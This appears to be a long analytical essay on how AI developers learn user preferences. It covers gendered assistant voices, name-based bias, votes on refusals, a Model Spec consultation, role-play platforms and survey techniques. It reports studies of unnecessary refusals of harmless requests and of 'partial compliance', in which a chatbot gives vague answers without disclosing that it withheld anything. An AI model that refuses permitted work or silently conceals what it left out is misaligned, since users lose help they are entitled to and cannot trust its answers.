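The favourite voice, Fable, averaged 5.3 for trust, and the least trusted, Sam, averaged 3.7. People rated Fable as by far the most human-like, and it was the only voice with a British accent, which British listeners may have found familiar. Sam, the non-binary voice, came from a project by Danielescu and colleagues that involved non-binary and transgender people in the design. In that project's survey, non-binary respondents rated Sam highly for trust and intelligence compared with a masculine and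 a feminine voice. A voice's ratings may depend on whether people hear it beside two alternatives or five, so neither study provides a fixed measure of how much people want an ambiguous voice.

De Cet and colleagues also told half of the participants in advance that the voices would be ambiguous. They write that this tended to make non-binary participants more critical, but their detailed results suggest the opposite. The non-binary participants who had *not* been told trusted the voices less than every other group did, and felt more aversion than the non-binary participants who had been told. Knowing that the ambiguity was deliberate may have made the voices more acceptable to them. If so, a company could get a different answer from the same people by adding a sentence of explanation, as is typical of constructed preferences.

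Asking people about gender-ambiguous voices in the abstract is also hard, because listeners disagree about what they hear. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, found that the gender listeners associated with a topic predicted the gender they heard in the voice discussing it, and that younger people tended to hear a more male-like voice. Two people who both say they would like a gender-neutral assistant may have different sounds in mind, and each may hear the voice they are given as a man's or a woman's.

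### Text that varies with the user

Ana can listen to the alternatives when she chooses an assistant's voice, but when she asks for career advice, she sees only one reply. If the assistant knows her name, it might have answered a man differently, but she never sees that answer. Her thumbs-up shows what she thinks of the reply she got. A preference about gendered treatment would be about how that reply differs from the one a man would have received. She can't have an informed view of a difference she doesn't know about, even if she answers honestly and the questions are well worded.

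Researchers can compare the replies a chatbot gives under different user names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave six of the company's models the same opening message under different names and had another AI model compare the replies. In one example, a user asked for "5" projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of educational and engineering suggestions varied with the gender that the name implied. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

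Even a woman who created a second account under a man's name would learn little from comparing one reply from each account, because a chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt under the same name. If it suggested engineering in 50% of replies under the man's name and 30% under hers, she would need about 93 replies under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

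Eloundou and colleagues allowed for this randomness by calculating a net rate:

net rate = share of pairs that follow a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If the model suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John, the pair of replies follows the stereotype. If such differences are only random, the opposite result will be equally common and the two shares will cancel out. Across ordinary English prompts, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. They were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%. The rates for the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Replies to men and women did not differ detectably in accuracy or clarity.

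Low rates can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. Names are only one clue to gender, and the method does not capture differences that arise because men and women write in different styles or ask about different things. All six models are now old.

The study found that, across four models and a set of tasks, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. This stage of training can also include deliberate efforts to reduce bias, so the reduction may not be due to ordinary users' ratings. But it shows that training based partly on people's preferences need not increase stereotyping overall.

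To find out what users think of such differences, a developer would have to show them both replies and explain that only the name had changed. Some users might be content with the differences. Eloundou and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a story a protagonist of the user's own gender, and Ana might like that. She might also like a model's simpler language until she learned that it uses more technical terms with men. Her first rating would have been sincere, but she would have given it without knowing the most important fact about the reply.

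### Suggestions that people accept or override

Writing assistants provide a different kind of evidence, because users accept or reject each suggested word. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked 414 people to write short stories. A control group wrote without help, while the others saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on a phone keyboard. For each story, the suggestions either followed stereotypes about gender and sexuality (such as "he" for a doctor) or went against them.

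In some scenarios, people wrote more stories that challenged a stereotype when the suggestions also challenged it. But they overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that challenged the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. The effects were clearer for occupations than for traits such as trustworthiness, which the stories often left vague.

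An override does not show why someone made it. A writer who changes "she" to "he" for a president may dislike the idea of a female president, have had a real president in mind, or have settled on the character before the suggestion appeared. Baumler and Daumé note that real-world statistics probably explain some of people's expectations.

The consequences for training could be the same in any of these cases. Suppose writers keep "he" 80% of the time when a keyboard suggests it for a president, and keep "she" 60% of the time. They would then accept 70% of suggestions from a keyboard that offers the two equally often, and 80% from one that always offers "he". A developer who trains the system to maximise acceptance will therefore push it towards never suggesting "she", even though writers usually keep it when it is offered.

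People have also preferred gendered text in advice about university subjects and careers. In experiments by Krause and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, both cited by Baumler and Daumé, participants overall preferred gender-biased recommendations to ones from which the researchers had tried to remove the bias. This preference was stronger among women in Krause and colleagues' study. A related experiment by Zipperling and colleagues found that people whose own decisions were more gender-biased relied more on an AI that took gender into account.

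Someone who rates a list of careers presumably considers whether they appeal to her, and has no reason to treat the rating as a judgment on stereotypes. If Ana gives a low rating to the suggestion that she become an engineer, a company can't tell from the rating whether she would dislike the work or has learned to think of it as unsuitable for her.

### Should preferences shaped by unjust norms count?

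Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it by adjusting to limited options or unjust norms. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster considers the fox's preference suspect because an unconscious process changed what the fox wanted to fit what he could get. He does not regard a preference as suspect in the same way when someone forms it by deliberately learning to be content with less.

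Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), puts more weight on what people have adjusted to. One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for less pay than men and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest because she thought this was just how things were. Nussbaum argues that Jayamma's acceptance does not make the arrangement just. She judges such cases against a list of capabilities she thinks everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

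Applied to female assistants, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Users have grown up with norms that cast women as helpers, and with products that had female voices by default.
2. These norms and products caused many users to prefer female assistants.
3. A preference that unjust norms or limited options have produced is poor evidence of what a person would want in fairer conditions.
4. Acting on the preference reinforces the norms and so harms women.
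5. Companies should therefore give the preference little or no weight when they design assistants.

The claim about causes is plausible but unproven. The effect of familiarity on ambiguous voices supports it, as do the mixed results for male and female voices, since a fixed human preference should appear more consistently. But Moradbakhti and colleagues cite research suggesting that a liking for female voices begins in infancy, perhaps because babies get used to their mothers' voices. A preference that comes from familiarity also need not come from injustice. British listeners may have preferred Fable because they were used to its accent, which would not be a reason to discount their ratings.

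The claim about evidence is too broad, because every preference has causes that the person did not choose. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers a narrower definition. A preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that did not support that flourishing, and we can expect her to change it in better ones. This definition might cover a woman who rules out engineering because she has been taught that it is not for women. It would not cover a woman who likes her satnav to have a female voice, since that preference does little to damage her prospects.

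The definition also fits badly when a preference harms somebody else. A man who enjoys ordering a deferential female assistant about may not harm his own flourishing. Moradbakhti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had used a female-sounding assistant then expected faster help from female subordinates than from male ones, and penalised the women's mistakes more harshly. If that result holds up, it is a reason against the design whether or not the man's preference is adaptive, but the argument needs better evidence than one experiment.

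Critics' more serious objection is that the argument lets designers disregard what women and men say about themselves. If a woman says she likes a female assistant, the designer can attribute her taste to sexist norms, but if she says she dislikes it, the designer can take her at her word, so no answer she gives could count against the designer's view. The women in Mitchell and colleagues' study preferred female voices both when asked and on the implicit measure, and it would be condescending to tell them, without further evidence, that they were wrong about what they like. Designers can also guess wrongly about other people's real interests. Anyone who had assumed, without asking, that non-binary people would welcome ambiguous voices would have missed the reaction that De Cet and colleagues found.

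Khader takes this objection seriously and argues that people who seem to accept deprivation have often made a reasonable bargain with the options they have, and that outsiders should talk to them to find out. On this view, suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a reason to investigate it and widen the person's options, but not to overrule her. The suspicion can also be tested, because under the last part of Khader's definition, an adaptive preference will change when conditions improve. If a woman has heard several good male and ambiguous voices over some weeks and still wants the female one, the case for calling her preference adaptive is much weaker.

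The weight the suspicion deserves also depends on what a company is deciding. If a company doesn't make a female voice the default, as Apple chose not to, a user who wants one can select it in a few seconds, and the company doesn't have to judge her reasons. Refusing to let her choose it would override her wishes about her own device because of a theory about other people. Career suggestions call for more care, since a woman can't ask for an option she never sees. An assistant could include engineering in Ana's list, tell her what the work involves, and let her reject it if she wants.

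## Preferences about harmful and sexual content

A user's choice of voice for her assistant has little effect on anyone else, but requests for harmful or sexual content can affect other people, and users may not want to admit to making them. Surveys about such content also tend not to separate three questions: what a person wants for herself, what she thinks others should be able to get, and what she thinks a company should allow.

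Suppose a survey asks Ana whether AI assistants should write erotic scenes. She finds such scenes dull and would never ask for one, but she thinks other adults should be able to get them. She would still prefer the assistant her nephew uses for homework to refuse, because the company can't be sure how old he is. These views are consistent, but a yes or no answer would hide at least one of them. A novelist might hold nearly the opposite views, wanting explicit scenes for her own book while supporting a company rule against them. Separate yes-or-no questions about what people want for themselves, what other adults should be able to get, and what a company's assistant should do would allow eight combinations of answers, while a single question allows only two.

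How much a user's preferences should count also depends on who could be hurt. If Ana asks whether she can safely exceed the dose on a packet of painkillers, a bad answer mainly endangers Ana, so her considered wishes should count for a lot. If she asks for an erotic scene about a named colleague, the colleague could be hurt, and Ana's wishes can't settle whether the assistant should write it. Some requests are hard to classify. A violent story may harm nobody, but if it describes a poisoning method that would work, a reader could use it to hurt someone.

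### Votes against refusals

Users usually dislike it when an assistant refuses a request. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest, with 88% accuracy in a test. The classifier distinguished ethical refusals, where a model declines because a request seems harmful, illegal or inappropriate, from technical ones, where the model lacks the ability or information to answer.

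| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%. If a developer left out ties and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the overall results, ethical refusals would score about 1.85 below the replies they were compared with. A reward model trained only on such votes would push an assistant strongly towards answering.

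Voters may be more tolerant of refusals when a request is plainly objectionable, but the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of the comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, which Pasch takes as a sign that people accept refusals they consider justified. However, the gap could also arise if the other model refused more often on flagged prompts. Suppose a refusal wins 4% of the time against an answer and 15% against another refusal. If the other model refuses 30% of unflagged prompts and 60% of flagged ones, refusals will win about 7% and 11% of the time, even if voters are no more tolerant of refusals on flagged prompts. The 15%, 30% and 60% in this example are invented.

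Refusals won only 5% of comparisons when the tool had flagged the prompt as sexual, compared with 15% when it had flagged the prompt as illicit. But the 5% figure is based on only 42 refusals, of which about two won. Pasch warns against concluding that sexual prompts raise no safety concerns, since views of them vary with culture, platform and the age of users.

An increase of one standard deviation in a refusal's length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Pasch suggests that users appreciate the effort of an explanation or an alternative. But across all replies, the same increase in length was associated with a win rate about 8 points higher, so most of the benefit may come from voters' general preference for longer text.

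Chatbot Arena voters don't have to explain their votes to an interviewer, so they have little reason to feel ashamed, and their votes are more candid than answers to a survey about erotica would be. But they choose to visit the site, and some may be there to test what models will do, which probably makes refusals look less popular than they are among users in general. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), which uses data from the same site, now called LMArena, notes that refusals can affect both which model people use and whether they send risky prompts at all. People who have given up asking for something don't appear in the votes.

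### What a low rating means

Users may vote against a refusal for reasons other than wanting the harmful answer. They may object to its tone, its lack of explanation or its implied accusation, or they may correctly judge that it was unnecessary. In Pasch's data, the moderation tool left 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals unflagged, and many of these were requests for things like light-hearted jokes or help cheating in a video game.

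A low rating is weak evidence of what people want instead. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (answers the AI had made up) than with refusals, though presumably few of them wanted false information. They may not have recognised it, or may have been glad to get any answer. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, although the assistant still withheld the answer.

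People can also dislike a refusal and still support the rule behind it. If Ana's assistant won't discuss painkiller doses, she may be annoyed and give it a thumbs-down, but still think it should be cautious with strangers who might be in danger. The company can learn from her thumbs-down how the refusal affected her, but not what she thinks of its policy.

### An experiment with assigned motives

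Arena data do not record why users sent their prompts. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned motives to participants. They recruited 480 Americans online and had each put eight ready-made questions to chatbots, four with a harmless motive and four with a harmful one. For example, a participant might ask how vaccines work as a medical student, or as someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful. Each reply was a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, or "partial compliance", a deliberately vague answer that did not indicate anything had been left out. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 sets of ratings.

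Full answers averaged about 5.5 for satisfaction, partial compliance 4.1 and flat refusals 2.1. Zheng and colleagues find it concerning that participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a harmful motive. But the questions looked innocent, and the researchers had screened every reply to exclude harmful content, so participants never chose a harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role.

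Zheng and colleagues also report that participants with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless ones. Their analysis can't establish this. It includes a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive, but in this design a reply suits the motive whenever the chatbot refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. The motive and the refusal together determine that term, so many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The data do determine how far ratings fell when a refusal replaced a full answer, and the published coefficients add up to these falls:

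| Reply instead of a full answer | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmful motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat refusal | −3.94 | −2.95 | −3.05 | −1.66 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.16 | −2.21 | −1.92 | −0.97 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.47 | −2.02 | −1.41 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.25 | −0.66 | −0.56 |

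On this reading, participants minded refusals less, and thought them less inappropriate, when their own motive was harmful. They still preferred an answer, but they took into account what it was for.

Partial compliance did best among the alternatives to a full answer, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it for combining safety with a good experience. Its ratings are hard to interpret because it conceals the refusal. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, partial replies scored only 1.3 points lower than full answers, while flat refusals scored 4.2 points lower. Many participants apparently did not realise that the chatbot had withheld anything. If Ana asks about her painkillers and gets a vague answer, she may think that is all there is to know, so a good rating from her would not show that she accepts being refused.

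After the task, participants said which kinds of requests chatbots should refuse. One of the four options combined illegal activity, physical harm and sexual content, so someone who would allow erotica but not instructions for a crime had no way to say so.

### AI judges are kinder to refusals

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o rank the same kinds of reply. The models often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was harmful. The motive affected their rankings more than it affected people's. On innocent-looking questions, most models favoured full answers when the motive was harmless and refusals when it was harmful. Their rankings differed more on requests that looked harmful, where two models ranked full answers first whatever the motive.

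The difference between users and AI judges also appears in Chatbot Arena data. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time when the site's visitors judged them, 31% when GPT-4o judged the same comparisons, and 27% when Llama 3 70B did. The difference was much smaller for technical refusals, so the AI judges do not simply favor refusals of every kind.

A developer who replaces users' votes with AI judgements will therefore probably get an assistant that refuses more. That may be right for some requests, since the person asking has no special authority over content that could hurt someone else. But the judge's leniency comes from its training and is not evidence of what the public thinks a company should allow.

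### Consulting the public on the rules

In its August 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI tried to learn what the public thinks its models should do. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each prompt had four replies, one from GPT-4o and three that OpenAI generated to represent different opinions about the best answer. Participants' views matched the Spec most closely on honesty, fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI found that disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

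The average agreement of about 80% is therefore weak evidence of agreement on these subjects. In a hypothetical case where people agreed with the Spec 85% of the time on nine-tenths of the prompts and 35% of the time on the rest, the average would still be 80%. A company that reported only the average could hide a rule that most people reject.

OpenAI asked participants to rank four replies by their own preference, then used the rankings to propose rules for everyone. Someone who ranks an explicit story first may mean that she would enjoy it, that an adult who asks for it should get it, or that it is the best written. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and gives the example of erotica, which participants judged without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. A reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported the changes a researcher had proposed, but OpenAI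 says that to be certain, it would have to go back and ask people about each change and its effects. In earlier pilot studies that OpenAI described in February 2025, participants had reviewed proposed rules as well as examples of behaviour.

OpenAI divided the proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, where people wanted something OpenAI already intended but the Spec stated badly. Its reviewers also considered risks that could not be seen from the rankings, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. Having reviewers consider these risks is sensible for content that may harm others, because people ranking replies to one request cannot see the effect of a million. But it also leaves OpenAI to decide when a risk outweighs what people said, so the consultation was only advisory.

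Shame could have affected the results in either direction. Participants ranked replies to prompts that OpenAI had written, so they could put an explicit reply first without admitting that they would ask for one. But they also had to explain their choice to the company in writing, which may have made some of them more cautious. People who object to sexual or graphic material may also have been less willing to take part, and their absence would make the results look more permissive.

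### Complaints of too much and too little

Users of role-play services discuss their own wishes much more openly. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied Character.AI, a platform where people create and share chatbots that play characters. It analysed 2,078 Reddit posts and creators' descriptions of 2,468 characters, of which 1,468 were among the most popular and 1,000 were chosen at random.

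Some of the Reddit users complained that chatbots had made a role-play more sexual or violent than they wanted, while many wanted more sexual or violent content. The platform had recently added filters, and one user objected that they now blocked even cuddling and kissing. Others described explicit scenes that the filters had missed. Users disagreed about whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting was responsible for unwanted content.

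These complaints don't necessarily call for opposite policies. An assistant that waits to be asked could satisfy both someone who requests an explicit scene and someone who gets one without asking, whereas adding or blocking sexual content for everyone would satisfy only one of them. At the time of the study, the platform admitted users aged 13 to 17, so a request for fewer filters could have come from a child. That request would show what the child wanted, but it would not give the company a reason to provide it.

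Forum posts can't show how common either complaint is. Suppose 100,000 users receive sexual content they don't want and 50,000 run into a filter they dislike. If one in 500 of the first group posts about it and one in 100 of the second, the forum will contain 200 complaints about unwanted content and 500 about the filter, although unwanted content is twice as common. Posting rates could easily differ this much, because people who find a chatbot's advances disturbing may leave, or may be embarrassed to describe them, while enthusiasts stay and organise against the filter. Pseudonyms make people more willing to admit to sexual wishes, but users who have left are still missing from the forum.

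Kieserman and colleagues chose forums devoted to chatbots, searched for posts about "addiction", and coded the posts to capture the range of experiences, not to estimate rates. They state that the results do not generalise to all users of such platforms. The posts also come from a particular period, and a change to a filter can produce a burst of complaints even if users' wishes stay the same.

The character descriptions avoid some of these problems, since people can choose a character without writing about it. An intimate relationship between character and user featured in 63% of the popular descriptions and 51% of the random sample. Violence or abuse featured in 22% and 12%, and an unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy, in 18% and 9%. Users are apparently drawn to characters that many of them might not defend in a survey. But a character may be popular because of a small number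 of very active users and the platform's own recommendations. The descriptions also show only what creators intended, not what happened in the conversations.

A user who chooses a possessive gangster as a fictional boyfriend may not want one in real life or approve of such men. Kieserman and colleagues note that unequal power is also common in popular romance novels. Choosing the character also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it might do, since a user may enjoy the menace and still object when the scene turns sexual.

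Outsiders can also misjudge the harm to users. One Reddit user role-played situations that had triggered episodes of mental illness, and called this an important part of recovery. A filter meant to protect vulnerable people might well have blocked those conversations. The user's account deserves weight because the risk was mainly to the user. But people whose health worsened might be less likely to post about it, so the account doesn't show that the practice is safe for others.

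### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Users' stated preferences can favour more restrictive rules. On social media, for example, people often say they want less of the material that holds their attention. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected.

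Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if the feed ranked posts by users' stated preferences. This feed contained less angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have reinforced views that users already held. For example, suppose Ana approves three calm posts from her own political side and one from the other, and rejects every angry post. A feed that follows her answers will contain no anger, but three-quarters of its posts will come from her side.

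Some users may have said they didn't want angry posts partly because enjoying them looks bad. This social desirability bias would exaggerate the demand for calmer posts, whereas self-selection among Chatbot Arena voters probably makes unrestricted answers seem more popular than they are. Engagement still wouldn't be a better guide to what these users want, because people also stop to read things that upset them.

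A feed built from honest answers would still reflect only what each person wants to read. Ana might prefer posts that agree with her and also think that democracy works better when people hear from their opponents. Unless the platform asks her about that view separately, its ranking will reflect only what she prefers to read.

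## Ways of asking that reduce distortion

With separate questions, a platform would know which of Ana's views an answer expresses, but the answer could still be dishonest, careless or uninformed. Survey researchers and economists have developed methods for each of these problems, but a method for one can make another worse. For example, a procedure that hides individual answers helps embarrassed people answer honestly, but it also makes the question harder to follow, so careless people make more mistakes.

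*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) attributes socially desirable answers to three motives: fear of material consequences such as legal trouble, fear of other people's judgement, and reluctance to admit something to oneself. In one study it reviews, 85% of the Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it. Hiding the answers can help with the first two motives but not the third, because respondents still know what they answered.

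| Problem | Method | Examples of where researchers have tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of exposure or judgement | Randomised response, list experiments | Surveys on tax, voting, cheating and hunting |
| Fear of judgement, or of admitting something to oneself | Questions about other people | Students who use AI, voters |
| Carelessness | Truth serum, real stakes | Recognition quizzes, people instructing AI agents |
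| Attempts to steer the system | Payments, rules that don't reward exaggeration | Mostly mathematical analysis |
| Difficulty expressing a preference | Concrete examples, training, rewording | People rating AI replies, players of a delivery game |
| Lack of information | Informed re-asking, deliberation | Users of AI shopping assistants, citizens discussing public policy |

Simple changes to how a question is asked can sometimes reduce distortion caused by shame. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone overstated their voting, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online. A company can also open with a forgiving sentence, such as "People differ in how they like an assistant to talk to them." Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping it under 25 words, but the evidence that such sentences work is mixed. In one study, supportive wording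 led people to report more sexual behaviour usually considered taboo. In another, on sexual media, it made a difference only among people who scored high on a social desirability scale. A forgiving sentence can also backfire by suggesting that the question is embarrassing or that the researcher expects a yes.

### Hiding an answer behind a die

Randomised response, which dates from 1965, protects people by making their answers partly random. Suppose Ana rolls a die that nobody else can see. If she rolls a 1 she says yes, and if she rolls a 6 she says no. On any other roll, she truthfully answers the question "Would you like your assistant to flirt with you?" Anyone who hears her say yes can't tell whether she meant it or rolled a 1.

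The company can still work out the share of people who want flirting, p, because it knows the odds:

share who say yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × p

If 30% say yes, p is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error (roughly, how far chance typically moves the estimate from the truth) is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) / (4/6) = 2.2 percentage points

If everyone answered honestly, a direct question would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and the company would need about 2,950 people to match that with the die. The die is still the better choice if enough people would lie, because it will typically come closer to the truth once lies push the direct result off by more than about 1.8 points.

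The protection is partial. If 20% of people want flirting, then 56% of those who say yes want it, compared with 5% of those who say no. Some people who roll a 1 may therefore refuse to say yes. If a quarter of those who roll a 1 refuse, the estimate falls from 20% to about 14%, and if they all refuse, it falls to −5%. Bursztyn and colleagues show that real surveys have produced negative estimates.

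People can understand the rules without trusting the method. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, which Bursztyn and colleagues describe, more than 79% of participants said they completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. Being asked to roll a die may even alarm people by suggesting that the question is dangerous.

Indirect survey methods often produce higher figures than direct questions. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) illustrates one such method with a survey on militant groups in Nigeria. Zhou (2019) reports that fewer than 10% of civilians there admitted to collaborating with militants when asked directly, whereas indirect methods put the share at 26%.

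A higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who ignores the die and answers at random will say yes half the time, and the formula treats this as a 50% chance that they want flirting. If nobody wanted it but a tenth of respondents answered this way, the estimate would be 5%. Researchers can detect such errors only if they know the true answers. Bursztyn and colleagues gathered studies in which researchers knew them, and found that the estimates varied widely around the truth and the method performed poorly in many settings.

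Another way to check is to ask about an invented person. In *Experimental validation of specialized questioning techniques in conservation*, people in Tanzania and Indonesia answered whether a described character hunted wildlife, using a die with the same odds. *Topic sensitivity still affects honest responding* also used fictional characters in Tanzania, and surveyed people about their own behaviour. As its title indicates, sensitive topics affected honesty even with the special technique.

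### Counting items on a list

In a list experiment, a company divides users into two groups at random. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I have used an assistant to plan a meal". The other sees the same three plus "I would like my assistant to flirt with me". Users in both groups report how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the groups average 1.6 and 1.8, the difference of 0.2 implies that 20% of users want their assistant to flirt with them.

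This method works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others, and if they count it when it is true. An answer of "four" reveals that the user agrees with every statement, including the extra one. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recommend short lists of statements that are seldom all true of the same person.

List experiments give imprecise estimates. If 500 people see each list, and the number of harmless statements true of a person has a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is about 5.4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 30%. The die method was more than twice as precise with the same number of people. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, add that simply subtracting the averages is an inefficient way to learn which kinds of people hold the view.

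Careless answers inflate the estimate. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, which has the same effect on the estimate as if half of them wanted flirting. If 5% of users want flirting and a fifth of respondents pick at random, the estimate will be about 14%.

Zhou reports that 2.4% of Nicaraguans admitted to vote buying when asked directly, while the estimate from indirect methods was 24.3%. The true rate may well be far above 2.4%, but the comparison alone can't show how much of the increase comes from more honest answers. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and in both the lists were less accurate than direct questions. Among Ugandan businesses, about 18% of reports of tax evasion were false with the list method, compared with 5% with the direct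 question. In a study of voter turnout, people seemed to give a plausible number without working through the list.

### Asking about other people

A company can also ask Ana whether other users would like a flirtatious assistant. She may describe her own wishes without having to admit they are hers, which could help even if she is hiding them from herself. This method depends on people projecting their own views onto others or knowing what others really want.

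Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas studied how many students use AI by asking students about their peers' use as well as their own. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, about 60% of students said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. When the researchers asked other undergraduates to explain the gap, many mentioned shame and worries about seeming incompetent. Fear of punishment may also contribute. On the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that some teachers threaten harsh consequences for using AI while students hear mixed messages from others.

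The gap doesn't show that 30% of students lied. The Hechinger Report notes that students may overestimate their peers' use because they see AI on so many screens. Students often overestimate how much their peers drink or have casual sex, too. The Hechinger Report gives sample sizes of 338 for the survey and 98 for the follow-up. It also describes the 90% as the share who believed that the *average* student uses AI. If so, the two figures measure different things. If exactly 60% of students use AI, every student could correctly say that the typical student does.

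People are at least as likely to misjudge others about flirtation, since few see how their friends talk to an assistant. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a better comparison. Half the participants estimate how many people *would say* they agree with something, and the other half estimate how many *would truly* agree. If Ana's fellow users expect 10% to say they want flirting and 25% to truly want it, they think some people hide that they want it. Any general tendency to overestimate should affect both figures. But the difference between them still measures beliefs about others' dishonesty, and those beliefs could be wrong.

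### Paying for careful answers

A company can pay for accuracy if it can tell a good answer from a bad one, but nobody has an answer key for Ana's tastes. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids the need for one. It asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. The basic score is

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

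An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the geometric mean of people's predictions, even if only a minority gives it.

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own views as evidence about others. Suppose Ana wants a flirtatious assistant and thinks 40% of users do, while Ben doesn't want one and thinks only 20% do. Suppose also that each knows what people on the other side estimate. Ana expects 40% to say yes, but knows that people like Ben will pull the average prediction down to about 26%, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. By the same reasoning, Ben expects "no" to be surprisingly common.

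| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, who wants it | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Ben, who doesn't | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Both expect to do better by telling the truth, although only one of them can be right about how common their view is.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had made up a third of the items. In the truth-serum groups, the top third of scorers won $25 each. In the other groups, the researchers asked everyone to be honest and gave $25 each to a random third. In both kinds of group, some people could also earn ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

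People in the truth-serum groups claimed to recognise fewer invented items but roughly as many real ones, and the difference was larger when they had a reason to exaggerate. They also spent almost a minute longer on the survey. In later experiments, the method did better than having people sign an oath to tell the truth. It also worked without an explanation, as people paid according to their scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on.

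Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents meet the proof's assumptions that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them correctly. Patterns of answering other than honesty can also be stable if everyone expects them. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models against flattery, notes that honesty may not be rewarded in a group as small as three. It also warns that predictions of 0% or 100% can produce unlimited penalties.

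The quiz mainly tested carelessness and boasting. Someone who is ashamed of wanting a flirtatious assistant might give up a chance at $25 to avoid admitting it, and the method doesn't hide their answer.

Attaching real consequences to answers is easier to explain. The company could tell Ana that her answer will set her assistant's style for the next two weeks, which gives her a reason to read the options. Ellis and Huang did something similar by tying participants' bonuses to the lotteries an AI agent chose for them. But the company would have to build the feature before knowing whether anyone wants it, and people who share a device might hide a preference if others would see the assistant act on it.

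### When raters try to steer the result

Stakes create a different problem when one person's answer affects everybody's assistant, because users can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five users rate how warm the assistant should be, from 0 to 10, and their ideal levels are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the company uses the average, it sets the warmth to 4. The user who wants a 6 can get closer to that by claiming to want a 10, which raises the average to 4.8.

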